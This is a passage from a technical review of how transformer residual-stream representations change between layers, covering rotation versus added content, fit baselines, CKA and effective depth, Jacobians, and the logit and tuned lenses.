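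The ratio x·y / ‖x‖², where x is the old state and y is the new one, helps distinguish growth from rotation. It measures how much of the old state remains along its original direction, without dividing by the length of the new state. The ratio stays at 1 after any number of additions perpendicular to x, but drops to 0.866 after a 30-degree rotation. It is not conclusive alone, because a layer that rotates the state and lengthens it along the old direction can also produce a ratio of 1.

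Normalization may explain why the stream grows. A block receives only the normalized state, so it cannot compute how large an update it needs to erase a feature. Making new features larger is easier and reduces the share of the old ones. In GPT-2 XL, the products of the V and O matrices in attention grow with depth at about the same rate as the stream, so at least some of the growth comes from the weights.

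In some GPT-Neo and Pythia models, however, the norm falls in the later layers. In GPT-2 XL, the first token's norm rises steeply and then declines. We therefore need to measure the growth in each model rather than assume a constant rate.

### Testing the fit

A fitted map can make unrelated states look related because it has so many free parameters. With 1,024 coordinates, a rotation has 523,776 and an affine map has about 1.05 million. An affine map can reproduce almost any later states exactly if there are no more than 1,025 tokens. For 10,000 tokens of unrelated Gaussian noise, a rough calculation gives an R² of 0.10 for the affine fit and 0.07 for the Procrustes fit on the tokens used for fitting. On new tokens, both values are slightly negative, so the predictions are worse than guessing the mean.

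CKA has a similar bias even though it involves no fitting. Gahtan and colleagues generated unrelated Gaussian states with N = 10,000 samples and d = 1,024 coordinates, and their average CKA was 0.093, which agrees with the approximation d / (N + d). With only 1,000 samples, the formula gives 0.51, so a CKA of 0.5 from a small sample may not indicate any similarity.

Tokens from the same passage resemble one another, so the fitting and test samples should come from different passages. We should also compute the layer means from the fitting sample only. Three controls then help to interpret the test score:

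- Shuffling the rows of Y before fitting destroys the pairing between tokens but keeps each layer's overall distribution. Any remaining fit does not come from matching tokens.
- A completely random rotation is too easy to beat, because it turns nearly every vector by about 90 degrees. If P is a random rotation, PQPᵀ turns the states through the same angles as Q, but in random planes. Comparing the two shows whether the particular directions matter.
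- An untrained model of the same design shows how much similarity the skip connections produce without any learning.

Labzin and colleagues used several such controls on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router at each layer sends every token to a few of many small networks, called experts. At each layer, they kept only the 15 to 63 directions of the residual stream that can change the router's choice. They then used Procrustes fits to align these directions across layers and tested whether a single linear map could predict each layer's aligned state from the previous one.

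For Granite, a 24-layer model, this map had an R² of 0.544 on held-out text when fitted rotations aligned the layers. The R² was 0.071 without alignment and 0.081 with random rotations. Shuffling the tokens removed nearly all of the benefit. Assuming that the states did not change after alignment gave an R² of 0.378, so much of the score came from states that barely changed once aligned.

The improvement from 0.071 to 0.544 could have arisen even if the residual stream does not rotate between layers, because Labzin and colleagues took each layer's coordinates from a singular value decomposition of that layer's router weights. The first coordinate at one layer therefore need not correspond to the first at the next. In the full stream, the skip connections give all layers the same coordinates, so the no-motion baseline is more meaningful.

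Their study also shows that part of the stream may not contain the information a probe needs, even if it is easy to predict from layer to layer. They compared the router directions with an equal number of principal components, the directions in which the whole stream varies most. In Granite, the principal components were easier to predict across layers, with an R² of 0.855 compared with 0.542 for the router directions. But a readout trained on the principal components recovered only 80 percent of the selected experts, compared with 99.9 percent for the router directions.

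### What effective depth leaves out

Gahtan and colleagues summarize how much the stream changes through a whole model with a single number, the effective depth. For a model with L layers, let ρ(k) be the average CKA between layers that are k apart. The effective depth is

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. If the states at different layers have nothing in common, D equals L. If every pair of layers has a CKA of 1, D equals 1.

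The sixteen language models tested had 6 to 64 layers but effective depths between 1.08 and 2.30. OLMo-2-7B scored 1.15 with 32 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.47 with the same number. Effective depth can be low even when every layer contributes equally. Suppose every layer adds an equally large write, unrelated to all the others. The stream at layer j is then a sum of j writes, i of which were already there at layer i. The CKA between the two layers is i/j, and the effective depth for L layers is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2.

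Fifteen of the models fell below even this value, by 21 to 44 percent, mostly because their writes resemble one another. Untrained models also scored low. Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had an effective depth of about 1.1, so one can infer little from a low value alone about what a model has learned.

The large length of first-token state vectors also affected the results. When Gahtan and colleagues rescaled every token's state to length 1 before averaging, Llama's shortfall grew from 24 to 41 percent. Gemma-3-12B, which had been the only model above 2L/(L + 1), went from 17 percent above it to 34 percent below.

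Effective depth cannot measure basis drift because it depends only on CKA, which, as Gahtan and colleagues say, misses rotations of the basis. If each layer of a 32-layer network only applied a different random rotation to the stream, a probe from one layer would fail at the next, but every CKA would be 1, and so would the effective depth. A network whose layers did nothing would have the same score. OLMo-2-7B's effective depth of 1.15 is therefore compatible with any amount of rotation in its basis.

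They also computed the effective depth with cosine similarity, which does respond to rotation. On a different set of texts, it rose from about 1.1 to 2.2 for OLMo-2-1B, which has 16 layers, and from 1.2 to 1.7 for OLMo-2-7B. It would be close to 32 in the imaginary network of random rotations, so these values are evidence against large rotations of the whole state at every layer. But they don't show whether a smaller rotation caused the increase, because new content also lowers the cosine more than CKA, as it did for the four points. A large mean or a persistent outlier dimension could also have kept the cosines high. Separating these effects would require a Procrustes fit on centred token states, with a no-motion baseline and a test on new text.

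## What measurements of transformers show from layer to layer

Early studies of transformers showed that neighbouring layers have similar states and that the similarity fades with distance. These studies could not establish whether layers cause this by rotating old content or by adding new content. Work from 2026 separates the two more directly, but its figures seem to conflict. In one small model, a rotation predicts the positions of concepts one layer later with an R² of 0.93, yet over longer spans the best rotation of the stream reaches only 0.33 to 0.38.

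### Early evidence of drift

After removing the two outlier dimensions of Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of every pair of layers. The similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart, and the final layer often differed sharply from those before it. A decoder fitted at one layer also worked less well at layers whose covariance was less similar. These results are good evidence of drift, but they don't show what kind of drift it is. In the four-point example, a rotation, a stretch and a new coordinate all gave a covariance similarity between 0.857 and 0.900.

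A near-zero cosine between GPT-2's initial embeddings and its later states doesn't necessarily mean that the first layer changed the basis. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) measured this cosine on 512 random tokens and found it was near zero at every later layer. The states also became 10.9 times as long in the first layer and 110 times as long by the last. If the first layer kept the embedding intact and added a perpendicular vector, that growth would already reduce the cosine to 1/10.9, or about 0.09, without moving any old direction.

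### What a linearity of 0.99 allows

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, reported a similarity of 0.99 between adjacent layers in GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models. Their formula allows any linear map, although they call the score a Procrustes similarity, which suggests a fitted rotation. On centred states it equals the affine-fit score described earlier, so a layer could rotate the whole stream by 90 degrees and still score 1. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the score to text and image tokens and confirms that it allows all linear maps.

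A layer can also score 0.99 without doing anything linear. Suppose it adds an update that is one tenth as long as the earlier state, perpendicular to it and completely unpredictable. The earlier state then accounts for 1/1.01, or about 99 percent, of the later state's variance. Razzhigaev and colleagues point to the same cause. They found that the updates were short compared with the residual stream, and that the score dropped significantly when they subtracted the earlier state, leaving only the layer's own contribution.

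Training small Mistral-style models with a penalty that pulled the states of adjacent layers toward the same direction made the layers' own contributions less linear. A high cosine similarity between two layers' states is therefore not evidence that the computation between them is simple.

### Principal axes in SliceGPT

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) shrink language models by rotating the stream at each block onto the principal components of its states, ordered from most variance to least. They then delete the last coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. With up to 25 percent of their parameters removed, Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99 percent of their performance on standard tasks, and Phi-2 kept 90 percent.

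The principal axes differ from block to block, so the rewritten model needs a different rotation at each block. The weights could completely absorb a single shared rotation, but separate rotations require the extra matrix on the skip path described earlier. If the columns of Q1 and Q2 are the principal axes before and after a block, this matrix is Q1ᵀQ2.

Grishina and colleagues show that SliceGPT is a special case of their own method, in which this extra matrix loses rows and columns along with the weights. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) proves that RMSNorm, the normalization that only divides by length, allows only a rotation and one overall scale, so the changes of axes cannot stretch some directions more than others.

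Q1ᵀQ2 describes how the directions of greatest variance change across the block, which can happen without basis drift. Suppose that past tense has a variance of 4 along the first axis and plural has a variance of 1 along the second. If a layer adds unrelated content with a variance of 9 along an unused third axis, the leading principal axis turns by 90 degrees, but the old readouts for past tense and plural still return the same values.

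### Continuity of single coordinates

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded all 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B's representation before every attention block and every MLP, at the last token of each of 1,000 WikiText-2 passages. They then correlated each coordinate's values at successive points. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. Attention blocks changed the coordinates less than MLPs did.

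The skip connection passes on every coordinate unchanged, whichever axes we choose, so we would expect high correlations whenever the writes are not too large. Fernando and Guitchounts nevertheless find this continuity unexpected, because the stream's design does not favour any particular axes. If a write is unrelated to a coordinate's old value, a correlation of 0.8 allows the write to have a standard deviation three quarters as large as the coordinate's. Rotating the states by 37 degrees in random planes would typically also give a correlation of about 0.8. The correlation therefore has the same ambiguity as the cosine, although it removes each coordinate's mean.

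The same study describes "rotational dynamics" in single coordinates, which are different from a rotation of the basis. When Fernando and Guitchounts plotted a coordinate's value against its change from one point to the next, the curve made an average of 10.7 loops over the 64 points. Any value that repeatedly rises and falls makes such loops, even if no feature changes direction.

### A 29-degree turn per layer

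Oskin trained nine 12-layer language models with 125 million parameters each, differing only in their seeds. In the usable models, he fitted a rotation to about 250,000 token states at neighbouring layers, then applied it to a separate set of directions for intermediate concepts. The rotation predicted the concepts' positions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming they did not move. On average, the concepts turned by about 29 degrees per layer.

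The 29 degrees and the 0.76 are nearly the same finding, because if every concept turned by 29 degrees and kept its length, the no-motion score would be cos² 29°, or 0.76. The fitted rotation raises the score from 0.76 to 0.93, removing about 70 percent of the remaining error, and this is the evidence that the concepts turn together. Oskin did not use the concepts to fit the rotation, so overfitting to them cannot explain the gain. One rotation per layer also retained 98 to 99 percent of the agreement on different inputs.

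This result describes encoding directions, so it does not show that old probes fail. A layer that copies a feature onto a second axis can produce a fitted rotation while leaving the old readout intact. Oskin's linear approximation of each layer's write suggests that the layers are not specialized for rotation and turn the stream about as much as arbitrary linear maps of the same size would. The antisymmetric part of the matrix, which turns the stream, has 0.675 to 0.687 times the norm of the whole matrix, compared with 0.706 for a random matrix.

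Over longer spans, Oskin fitted rotations to the token states and scored them on those states instead of on concepts. The best rotation had an R² of 0.33 from layer 1 to layer 6, and 0.38 from layer 8 to layer 11. He estimates that new content makes up 81 percent of the later state in the earlier span and 64 percent in the later one. In the earlier span, the rotation's 33 percent and the new content's 81 percent add up to 114 percent, so they cannot be shares of the same total. As a control, he inserted a known rotation between two layers, and the fit recovered it with an R² of 1.00.

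The growth of the stream is enough to explain these low long-span scores, without any rotation of the stream as a whole. Its length increased by a factor of 1.59 over the earlier span and 1.74 over the later one. If the layers left the old state unchanged and added only unrelated content, the Procrustes fit would have an R² of 1/1.59², or 0.40, over the earlier span and 1/1.74², or 0.33, over the later one. The measured values are close to these.

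Oskin also searched for tokens whose states turn a long way without gaining much content. He fitted a separate rotation to each of 44 token types, using about 700,000 positions per model. The best candidates were function words and punctuation, but their fits had an average R² of only 0.20 and a maximum of 0.50. He concludes that rotation is "not an operation this network performs", which is hard to reconcile with his 29-degree result. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the layers write the final prediction into the stream late, rather than rotating accumulated content into place.

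These numbers come from a single-author preprint about small models. Oskin's averages include only the five of nine seeds that produced a usable model. He screened the runs partly by how many directions their states occupied, so the selection depended on the geometry he was studying. The turn could be different in models that failed his screen, or in much larger ones.

### Six instruction-tuned models

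Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026), in *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, studied six instruction-tuned models on code-writing and translation tasks. They split each step between layers into a rotation and a non-rigid remainder. The rotation was nearly the same size at every step, while the remainder varied and was largest at the final step.

Total movement was typically larger in the early and late layers than in the middle third. Since the rotation hardly varied, the differences in movement probably came from stretching, new content or shifts of the mean. Within each model, the curves were almost the same across tasks, except at the last layer, where translation into languages other than English produced more movement and a larger remainder than translation into English.

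The constant rotation is harder to interpret than the changing remainder. If we measure a rotation's size by weighting all directions equally, we include directions in which the states barely vary and noise largely determines the fit. Those directions could keep the total steady even if the main features turned by different amounts at different depths. Repeating the fit with shuffled tokens would show how much of the total comes from noise. Bhattacharya and Kolli present their results as descriptive regularities, not causal explanations.

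### How much of a write is new

In a later preprint, *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin reports that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear map of the state it received, whatever token the model is about to predict. The preprint's five successful seeds have perplexities that average 19.17 and range from 19.00 to 19.65. The earlier preprint gives the same average and range, so the two almost certainly describe the same five models and are not independent replications.

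Given this finding, some of the "new content" left over from a Procrustes fit, which Oskin puts at 64 to 81 percent, may be old content in a different form. A linear probe on the old state could already have extracted anything that a linear map of that state contains.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) defines new content more strictly. It fits one affine map per layer transition, shared by all tokens and sentences, and calls whatever the map fails to predict the "layerwise novelty". In tests on parallel sentences in English and four other languages, using Mistral-7B, OLMo-3-7B and EuroLLM-9B, the novelty in the middle layers was generally more similar across languages than the full states were. Simply subtracting successive states improved similarity less consistently. This suggests that the novelty contains meaningful information as well as noise, and that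 the affine map isolates this information better than subtraction does.

*Through the Looking Glass* also measures how much of a write's direction survives to the final readout. A write made before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction, while one made in the last third of the model keeps up to eight tenths. Oskin attributes the early loss to the bottom two layers, which erase the input token and store it in other directions. He says that between the bottom two layers and the top one, the stream carries a write "in the coordinates it was written in".

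That seems to contradict a basis that turns by 29 degrees at every layer. One possible explanation is that the layers mainly turn the directions they use. Oskin reports that the model uses about a quarter of the stream's width, and the same quarter at every depth. Concepts could then turn within those roughly 190 dimensions, while anything written in an unused direction would pass along the skip connections unchanged. If so, a test with random directions would underestimate the drift of real features.

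### Early and late Jacobians

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* computes each layer's Jacobian, including the skip connection, for 1,000 WikiText-2 samples in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. It describes the Jacobians as dominated by rotation in the early layers and nearly symmetric in the late ones.

Much of this description relies on a measure called self-alignment, which compares the 64 input directions a layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions it sends them to. A symmetric matrix scores 1, and unrelated sets of directions score about 0.016. In Llama, self-alignment rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29.

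The low early scores show that these layers send their strongest inputs to quite different directions, but a layer can do this without rotating its features. Suppose a layer leaves every feature in place and also copies past tense onto an unused axis at ten times its original strength. All the old readouts still work, but the layer's strongest input and output directions are 79 degrees apart, which gives a self-alignment of 0.04 for that pair.

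Other measurements in the same study count against a pure rotation in the early layers:

- The condition number, the ratio between a layer's strongest and weakest amplification, is about a million in Llama's early layers. For a rotation it is 1.
- The Henrici departure is zero for both rotations and symmetric matrices. In Llama it is 0.91 in the early layers and falls to 0.47 in the late ones.

The early layers therefore stretch the stream enormously, in addition to any rotation. The study also reports that about 98 percent of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs. Each pair describes a plane that the layer rotates, but the percentage does not indicate how far the planes rotate. It is also close to the figure for a random matrix with 4,096 rows, which has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99 percent of its eigenvalues are complex.

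The near-symmetry of the late layers comes mostly from the skip connection. Subtracting the identity matrix from the Jacobian leaves the block's own response, whose self-alignment stays below about 0.20 at every depth, so even the late blocks are not close to symmetric themselves. The size of this response relative to the full Jacobian falls from 0.963 to 0.518 across the layers, so the identity matrix accounts for more of the total in the late layers.

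Comparing OLMo before and after training helps to separate the effect of the architecture from that of learning.

| OLMo 3 7B | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-alignment before training | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Self-alignment after training | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The middle and late layers of an untrained model are nearly symmetric. Training makes the early, middle and late layers less symmetric, and the late layers change least.

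The study then multiplies the Jacobians of all of Llama's layers to see how a change at the input affects the final state. The product has an effective rank of 6.7, compared with 4,096 for any sequence of pure rotations, so Llama as a whole does not rotate its stream rigidly. The study infers that only about seven input directions survive, but effective rank gives more weight to strongly amplified directions. A network that amplified one direction a hundredfold and passed on the other 4,095 unchanged would have an effective rank of about 20 without losing any of them.

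### Reconciling the figures

The results differ in what they compare, over what distance, and with what kind of map.

| Source | What it compares | Span | Map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | centred token states | one layer | any linear map | about 0.99 |
| Oskin | concept positions | one layer | rotation fitted to tokens | 0.93 |
| Oskin | concept positions | one layer | no motion | 0.76 |
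| Oskin | centred token states | layers 1 to 6 | best rotation | 0.33 |
| Oskin | centred token states | layers 8 to 11 | best rotation | 0.38 |
| *Through the Looking Glass* | a layer's write | one layer | fixed linear map | about three quarters |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | one coordinate across samples | half a layer | none | correlation above 0.8 |

A linear fit can reproduce any rotation, so its score of 0.99 is consistent with a 29-degree turn. The score is also consistent with writes that are only partly linear. A 29-degree turn requires a write about half as long as the state. If a quarter of the write's squared length is unpredictable, that part is only about 6 percent of the state's squared length, and the linear fit would score about 0.94. Shorter writes would raise the score further.

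The longer span explains only part of the gap between 0.93 and 0.33. If each layer preserved 93 percent of the variance and lost the rest independently, about 65 to 70 percent would remain from layer 1 to layer 6. Oskin's choice of what to compare probably matters more. Token states include what each layer adds for a particular context. If the concept positions are averages over many contexts, most of those additions cancel and the shared rotation is easier to see.

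Oskin's fits to token states subtract the mean, while ordinary cosine comparisons often do not. In the earlier example with a large constant coordinate, a 30-degree rotation lowered the raw cosine only to 0.995, so a raw cosine near 1 is not strong evidence against a 29-degree rotation.

The Jacobians and the fitted rotations can also disagree. Oskin found a cosine similarity of only 0.44 between the best linear fit to a layer's writes and the layer's average Jacobian. The similarity rose to 0.98 when he replaced the real states with Gaussian ones that had the same mean and covariance. So on real text, a layer's response to small changes poorly predicts how it moves the states as a whole.

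### From one layer to six

A turn of 29 degrees corresponds to a cosine of about 0.875. To estimate the change over several layers, we have to assume something about how the turns combine. If each layer turns a direction independently of the previous turns, the expected cosines multiply, and after six layers

0.875⁶ ≈ 0.45,

which is an angle of about 63 degrees. If all six turns were in the same plane, they would add up to 174 degrees and the direction would almost reverse. If every second turn undid the one before it, the direction would end where it started. None of Oskin's one-layer figures tells us which of these cases applies.

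Vectors trained for another purpose roughly follow the independent pattern. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a model with a separately learned vector at each layer for marking text with a visual quality. The vectors of adjacent layers have a cosine of 0.74, and those eight or more layers apart have a cosine of 0.06. Independent turns would give 0.74⁸, or 0.09, at eight layers and less beyond that. Training optimized each vector for its effect when added to the stream, so the vectors do not show where the model itself stores the quality.

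Concept directions can change just as much. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) defines a concept's direction as the difference between the average states of two contrasting sets of text, and its allocation zone as the layers where the concept forms. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.285 between the directions at the start and end of this zone across 493 concept-model pairs, about what nine or ten independent 29-degree turns would produce. However, we would expect a model to add content about the concept in these layers, which can tilt the direction even if the earlier content remains.

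The angle per layer probably also depends on the number of layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* fitted linear maps from the residual streams of shallow models to those of deeper ones. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that deeper models spread similar computations over more layers. If a 48-layer model spread the total change in Oskin's 12-layer model evenly over its layers, each layer would need to turn the stream by about 14 degrees, assuming the turns are independent. Comparing models by relative depth is therefore safer than applying 29 degrees per layer to all of them.

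### The jump at the last layer

In many language models, the hidden state changes little across each middle layer and much more at the end. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured this in eight open models from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They define a layer's displacement as (1 − cosine)/2, where the cosine is between the raw hidden states before and after the layer. Most middle layers had a displacement below 0.1, or a cosine above 0.8. In the model with the largest jump, the cosine across the last layer was 0.44 lower than across the layer before it. In another model, most of the jump came in the second-to-last layer.

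The jump grows during training. Shibata and colleagues express its size as the increase in displacement times 100. In Pythia 12B, it grew from 1.1 after a fifth of training to 10.0 at the end. In OLMo 7B, it grew from 4.9 to 10.3. They also trained two models with 170 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different batch sizes. The jump was 1.9 in the model trained for 20,000 updates and 7.2 in the one trained for 200,000, so its size depends on more than the amount of text.

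A model can predict well without a large jump. Shibata and colleagues added a penalty on displacement to the training loss of Llama-style models with 170 million, 1 billion and 3.4 billion parameters. Penalizing only the last layer moved the jump to the layer before it, so they penalized every layer, with more weight on later ones. These models had smaller jumps and performed better on downstream tasks than models trained without the penalty.

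We cannot tell from raw cosines whether the last layer rotates old content, but the other evidence suggests that rotation is not the main change there. Bhattacharya and Kolli found that the non-rigid remainder peaked at the final step while the rotation stayed nearly constant. In Oskin's models, the last few layers add the prediction to the residual stream, and its norm grows considerably.

A large jump can also occur when the late Jacobians are close to the identity. If a layer adds the same long vector b to every state, the states can turn sharply, but the Jacobian of h + b is exactly the identity, so every feature direction stays intact. Measuring the jump again with centred states would show how much of it comes from such a shift of the mean.

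## Decoding one layer with another layer's readout

The fits described so far compare entire sets of states. Someone with a probe usually wants to know only whether a particular readout still works at another layer. In every language model, the unembedding is a readout trained on a single layer, the last. Applying it to earlier states is a simple test of whether the layers share a basis, but it can fail for reasons unrelated to the basis.

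### The logit lens

Let U be the unembedding and norm the final normalization. The final state h(L) is h(l) plus the writes of all the layers from l onward, so the model's token scores are

U·norm(h(l) + F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … + F(h(L−1))).

The logit lens sets every write in this sum to zero and returns

U·norm(h(l)).

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in 2020. On GPT-2, the decoded predictions moved fairly steadily toward the model's final answer with depth. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the lens recovered little from GPT-Neo, a similar family of open models. Running the last layer before decoding, instead of skipping all the remaining layers, partly helped. But in an example from Belrose and colleagues, even this version produces no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

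Setting the later writes to zero can go wrong in at least four ways.

| Cause of failure | What the later layers do | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing average write | add nearly the same vector to every state | add a constant |
| Outlier dimension | shrink a very large coordinate before the output | remove or rescale that coordinate |
| Changed basis | move existing features to new directions | apply a rotation or another linear map |
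| Answer not yet computed | work out the prediction from other information | none, because there is nothing to decode |

For the first, suppose that a state's first coordinate is its score for "walked" and its second is its score for "dogs". If the later layers add (3, 0) to every state, the state (1, 2) becomes (4, 2). The model predicts "walked", but the lens reads (1, 2) and returns "dogs".

An outlier dimension can distort the probabilities without changing their order. Suppose the state is (2, 1, 60) and two tokens' scores are its first and second coordinates after normalization. Normalization divides the state by the root mean square of its coordinates, so the scores differ by only 0.03. If the third coordinate were 0, they would differ by 0.77.

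The fourth case is not really a failure of the lens. After "The capital of France is", the last position cannot predict "Paris" until attention has brought it information about France, so the lens is correct if it does not return "Paris" before then.

### Four to five bits of bias

To look for systematic errors, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each vocabulary token over a large text sample and compared the results with the model's final probabilities, averaged the same way. They measured the difference, or bias, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives the model's usual predictions too little probability by a typical factor of 16. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits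 on the same measure.

Missing information alone would not produce such a bias. A decoder that ignored the text and always returned the model's average token frequencies would be useless but have zero bias. GPT-Neo's bias therefore points to at least one of the other three causes, though we cannot identify which from the bias alone. A rotation can also produce the bias, because it moves the average state to a direction that the unembedding decodes differently.

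In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens fails in another way. At more than half the layers, its top token is often the input token instead of a plausible next token. We would expect this in a model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, whenever the input token's embedding still dominates the state. The lens would then be correctly decoding the input token in a basis that has not drifted, and only the prediction would be missing.

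### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to repair these problems by learning a correction for each layer. They first add a constant vector b, which stands in for the average of the missing writes. They then multiply the state by a matrix A, which can move features to the directions that the unembedding expects and shrink outlier dimensions. The lens returns

U·norm(Ah(l) + b).

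Together, A and b are called a translator. The model and its unembedding stay fixed during training, so each layer needs only a d × d matrix and a vector. Learning a new unembedding for every layer took many more training steps and often gave worse predictions.

For each token, training reduces the KL divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q, which is the sum of p·log(p/q) over the vocabulary. Because the target is the model's own prediction instead of the actual next word, a translator cannot lower its loss by learning facts about the text that the model does not use. Each translator starts as the identity, which makes the lens a logit lens, and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training uses gradient descent with momentum and a weight decay of 0.001.

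In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens and had much less bias. Its predictions also varied less between independently trained models.

### Moving a translator between layers

Belrose and colleagues also applied each translator from Pythia 12B to the states of other layers, much like moving a probe between layers. Their transfer penalty is the translator's cross-entropy loss on the new layer minus its loss on the layer it was trained for. The penalties were low overall, especially between nearby layers. They had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the similarity of the two layers' covariance matrices, so translators transferred less well between layers whose covariances differed more.

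The correlation does not show that changes in covariance cause the penalty. Both measures change with the distance between layers, which would make them correlate even if neither affected the other. Comparing pairs of layers at the same distance would be a better test.

The penalties were also higher when a translator moved from a layer with Pythia's outlier dimensions (layer 5 or later) to one without them than when it moved the other way. The translator may depend on an outlier and fail when it is absent. But these moves all go from a later layer to an earlier one, and earlier states usually contain less information about the prediction, so the loss could rise even if the two layers had the same basis. Subtracting the loss of a translator trained on the new layer would remove this effect.

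Low penalties also need to be compared with a baseline. A translator that relied entirely on its constant term would ignore the states, so it would transfer to every layer with no penalty.

### A translator can do later work

A translator can predict the output well by doing a later layer's calculation itself, so good predictions do not show that the earlier state already held the answer in a rotated form. For example, suppose a state (a, 0) stores past tense on its first axis, and the score for the word "ago" is the second coordinate. A later layer writes 2a to the second axis, so the final state is (a, 2a). The translator can learn the same map and predict "ago" from the earlier state, even though no existing feature has rotated.

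This can happen even at the embeddings. If "York" usually follows "New", a translator can learn to turn the embedding of "New" into a high score for "York" before any layer has run. Such a result shows that the embedding is enough to predict "York", but not that it contains a hidden representation of "York".

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports the effect in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The paper's own derivative-based decoder returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens returned "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the tuned lens recovered those steps less often than either the logit lens or the new decoder.

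Restricting the tuned lens's matrix A to a rotation would make the lens a better test of basis drift, because a rotation cannot copy or amplify a feature. But minimizing the KL loss would still favor any rotation that helped predict the output. A rotation fitted to the hidden states alone is more reliable evidence of drift.

### When the translator stays near the identity

A can stay close to the identity even if the basis has changed, because training starts from the identity and may do little to move A away from it. Gradient descent learns a correction for a direction more slowly if the states vary less along it. For a direction with one hundredth of the usual variance, learning takes roughly a hundred times as many steps, so 250 steps may leave A almost unchanged in that direction.

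Weight decay strengthens this preference if it applies to D in A = I + D, as in a residual block. If it applies to A itself, it pulls the translator toward zero.

Gurnee and colleagues found a near-identity map in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. For the same vocabulary token, the readout directions of the logit lens and the tuned lens had a cosine of about 0.9. When the team removed the tuned lens's learned constant, the difference between the two lenses' predictions nearly vanished. So the tuned lens predicted better at these depths because it corrected the average, which is not evidence for or against a rotation. Retraining the translators from several different starting matrices would show whether the data favour the identity or the first runs just stayed near it.

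### Causal tests of the tuned lens

A decoder might rely on information in the state that the model never uses. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by searching for the directions that most influence the tuned lens, each at right angles to those before it. To measure a direction's influence, they replaced the state's component along it with its average value and recorded how much the lens's output changed. They then made the same replacement in the running model.

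At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions' influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with their influence on the model. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The directions influenced the model somewhat more overall, so the model probably also uses information that the lens does not.

In a second test, the team checked whether the lens's and the model's outputs changed in the same way, not just by similar amounts. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the state's components along them with those from a different text. They then compared the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's token probabilities. The changes agreed more at deeper layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

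These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens depends on irrelevant correlations, but they provide little evidence about rotation. After an intervention at layer 18, the model's remaining layers run as usual and can rotate the changed direction, copy it or use it to compute something new. The two outputs could agree in any of these cases.

### Mapping one layer directly to another

The tuned lens always maps a state to the output. *Jump to Conclusions* (Din and colleagues, 2023) instead learns direct maps from one layer to another. Such a map is more useful for moving a probe from layer 10 to layer 12, because the probe does not depend on the unembedding.

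The choice of loss also affects which features are preserved. Like the fits described earlier, a least-squares map between states can lose a low-variance feature with almost no effect on its R². A translator trained on the output has to keep that feature if the prediction depends on it, but can discard one with much higher variance that does not affect the prediction.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin tested least-squares maps by using them in place of a layer. When he replaced one layer's write at the position being predicted, his 12-layer model still produced the same token in a median of 92 percent of cases. Residual networks can often tolerate losing a layer, so this result needs a comparison with deleting the write.

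He reports that the maps explain a median of 74 percent of a write when any linear map is allowed and 63 percent when only rotations are, but these figures are ratios of lengths. R² uses squared lengths, which gives about 55 and 40 percent. A fixed linear map therefore leaves more of a write unexplained than the 74 percent figure suggests.

### Predictive subspaces

Translators can also be used as measurements. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote each translator's matrix as I + D, took the input directions that D amplifies most, and named the span of these directions the predictive readout subspace.

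The similarity score for neighbouring layers is the average cosine of the principal angles between their two subspaces. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. In all eight models, the score rose through the early layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and fell near the end. On average, these phases took up 20, 59 and 21 percent of the depth. As model depth increased, the middle phase got longer, while the first and last phases grew only slowly.

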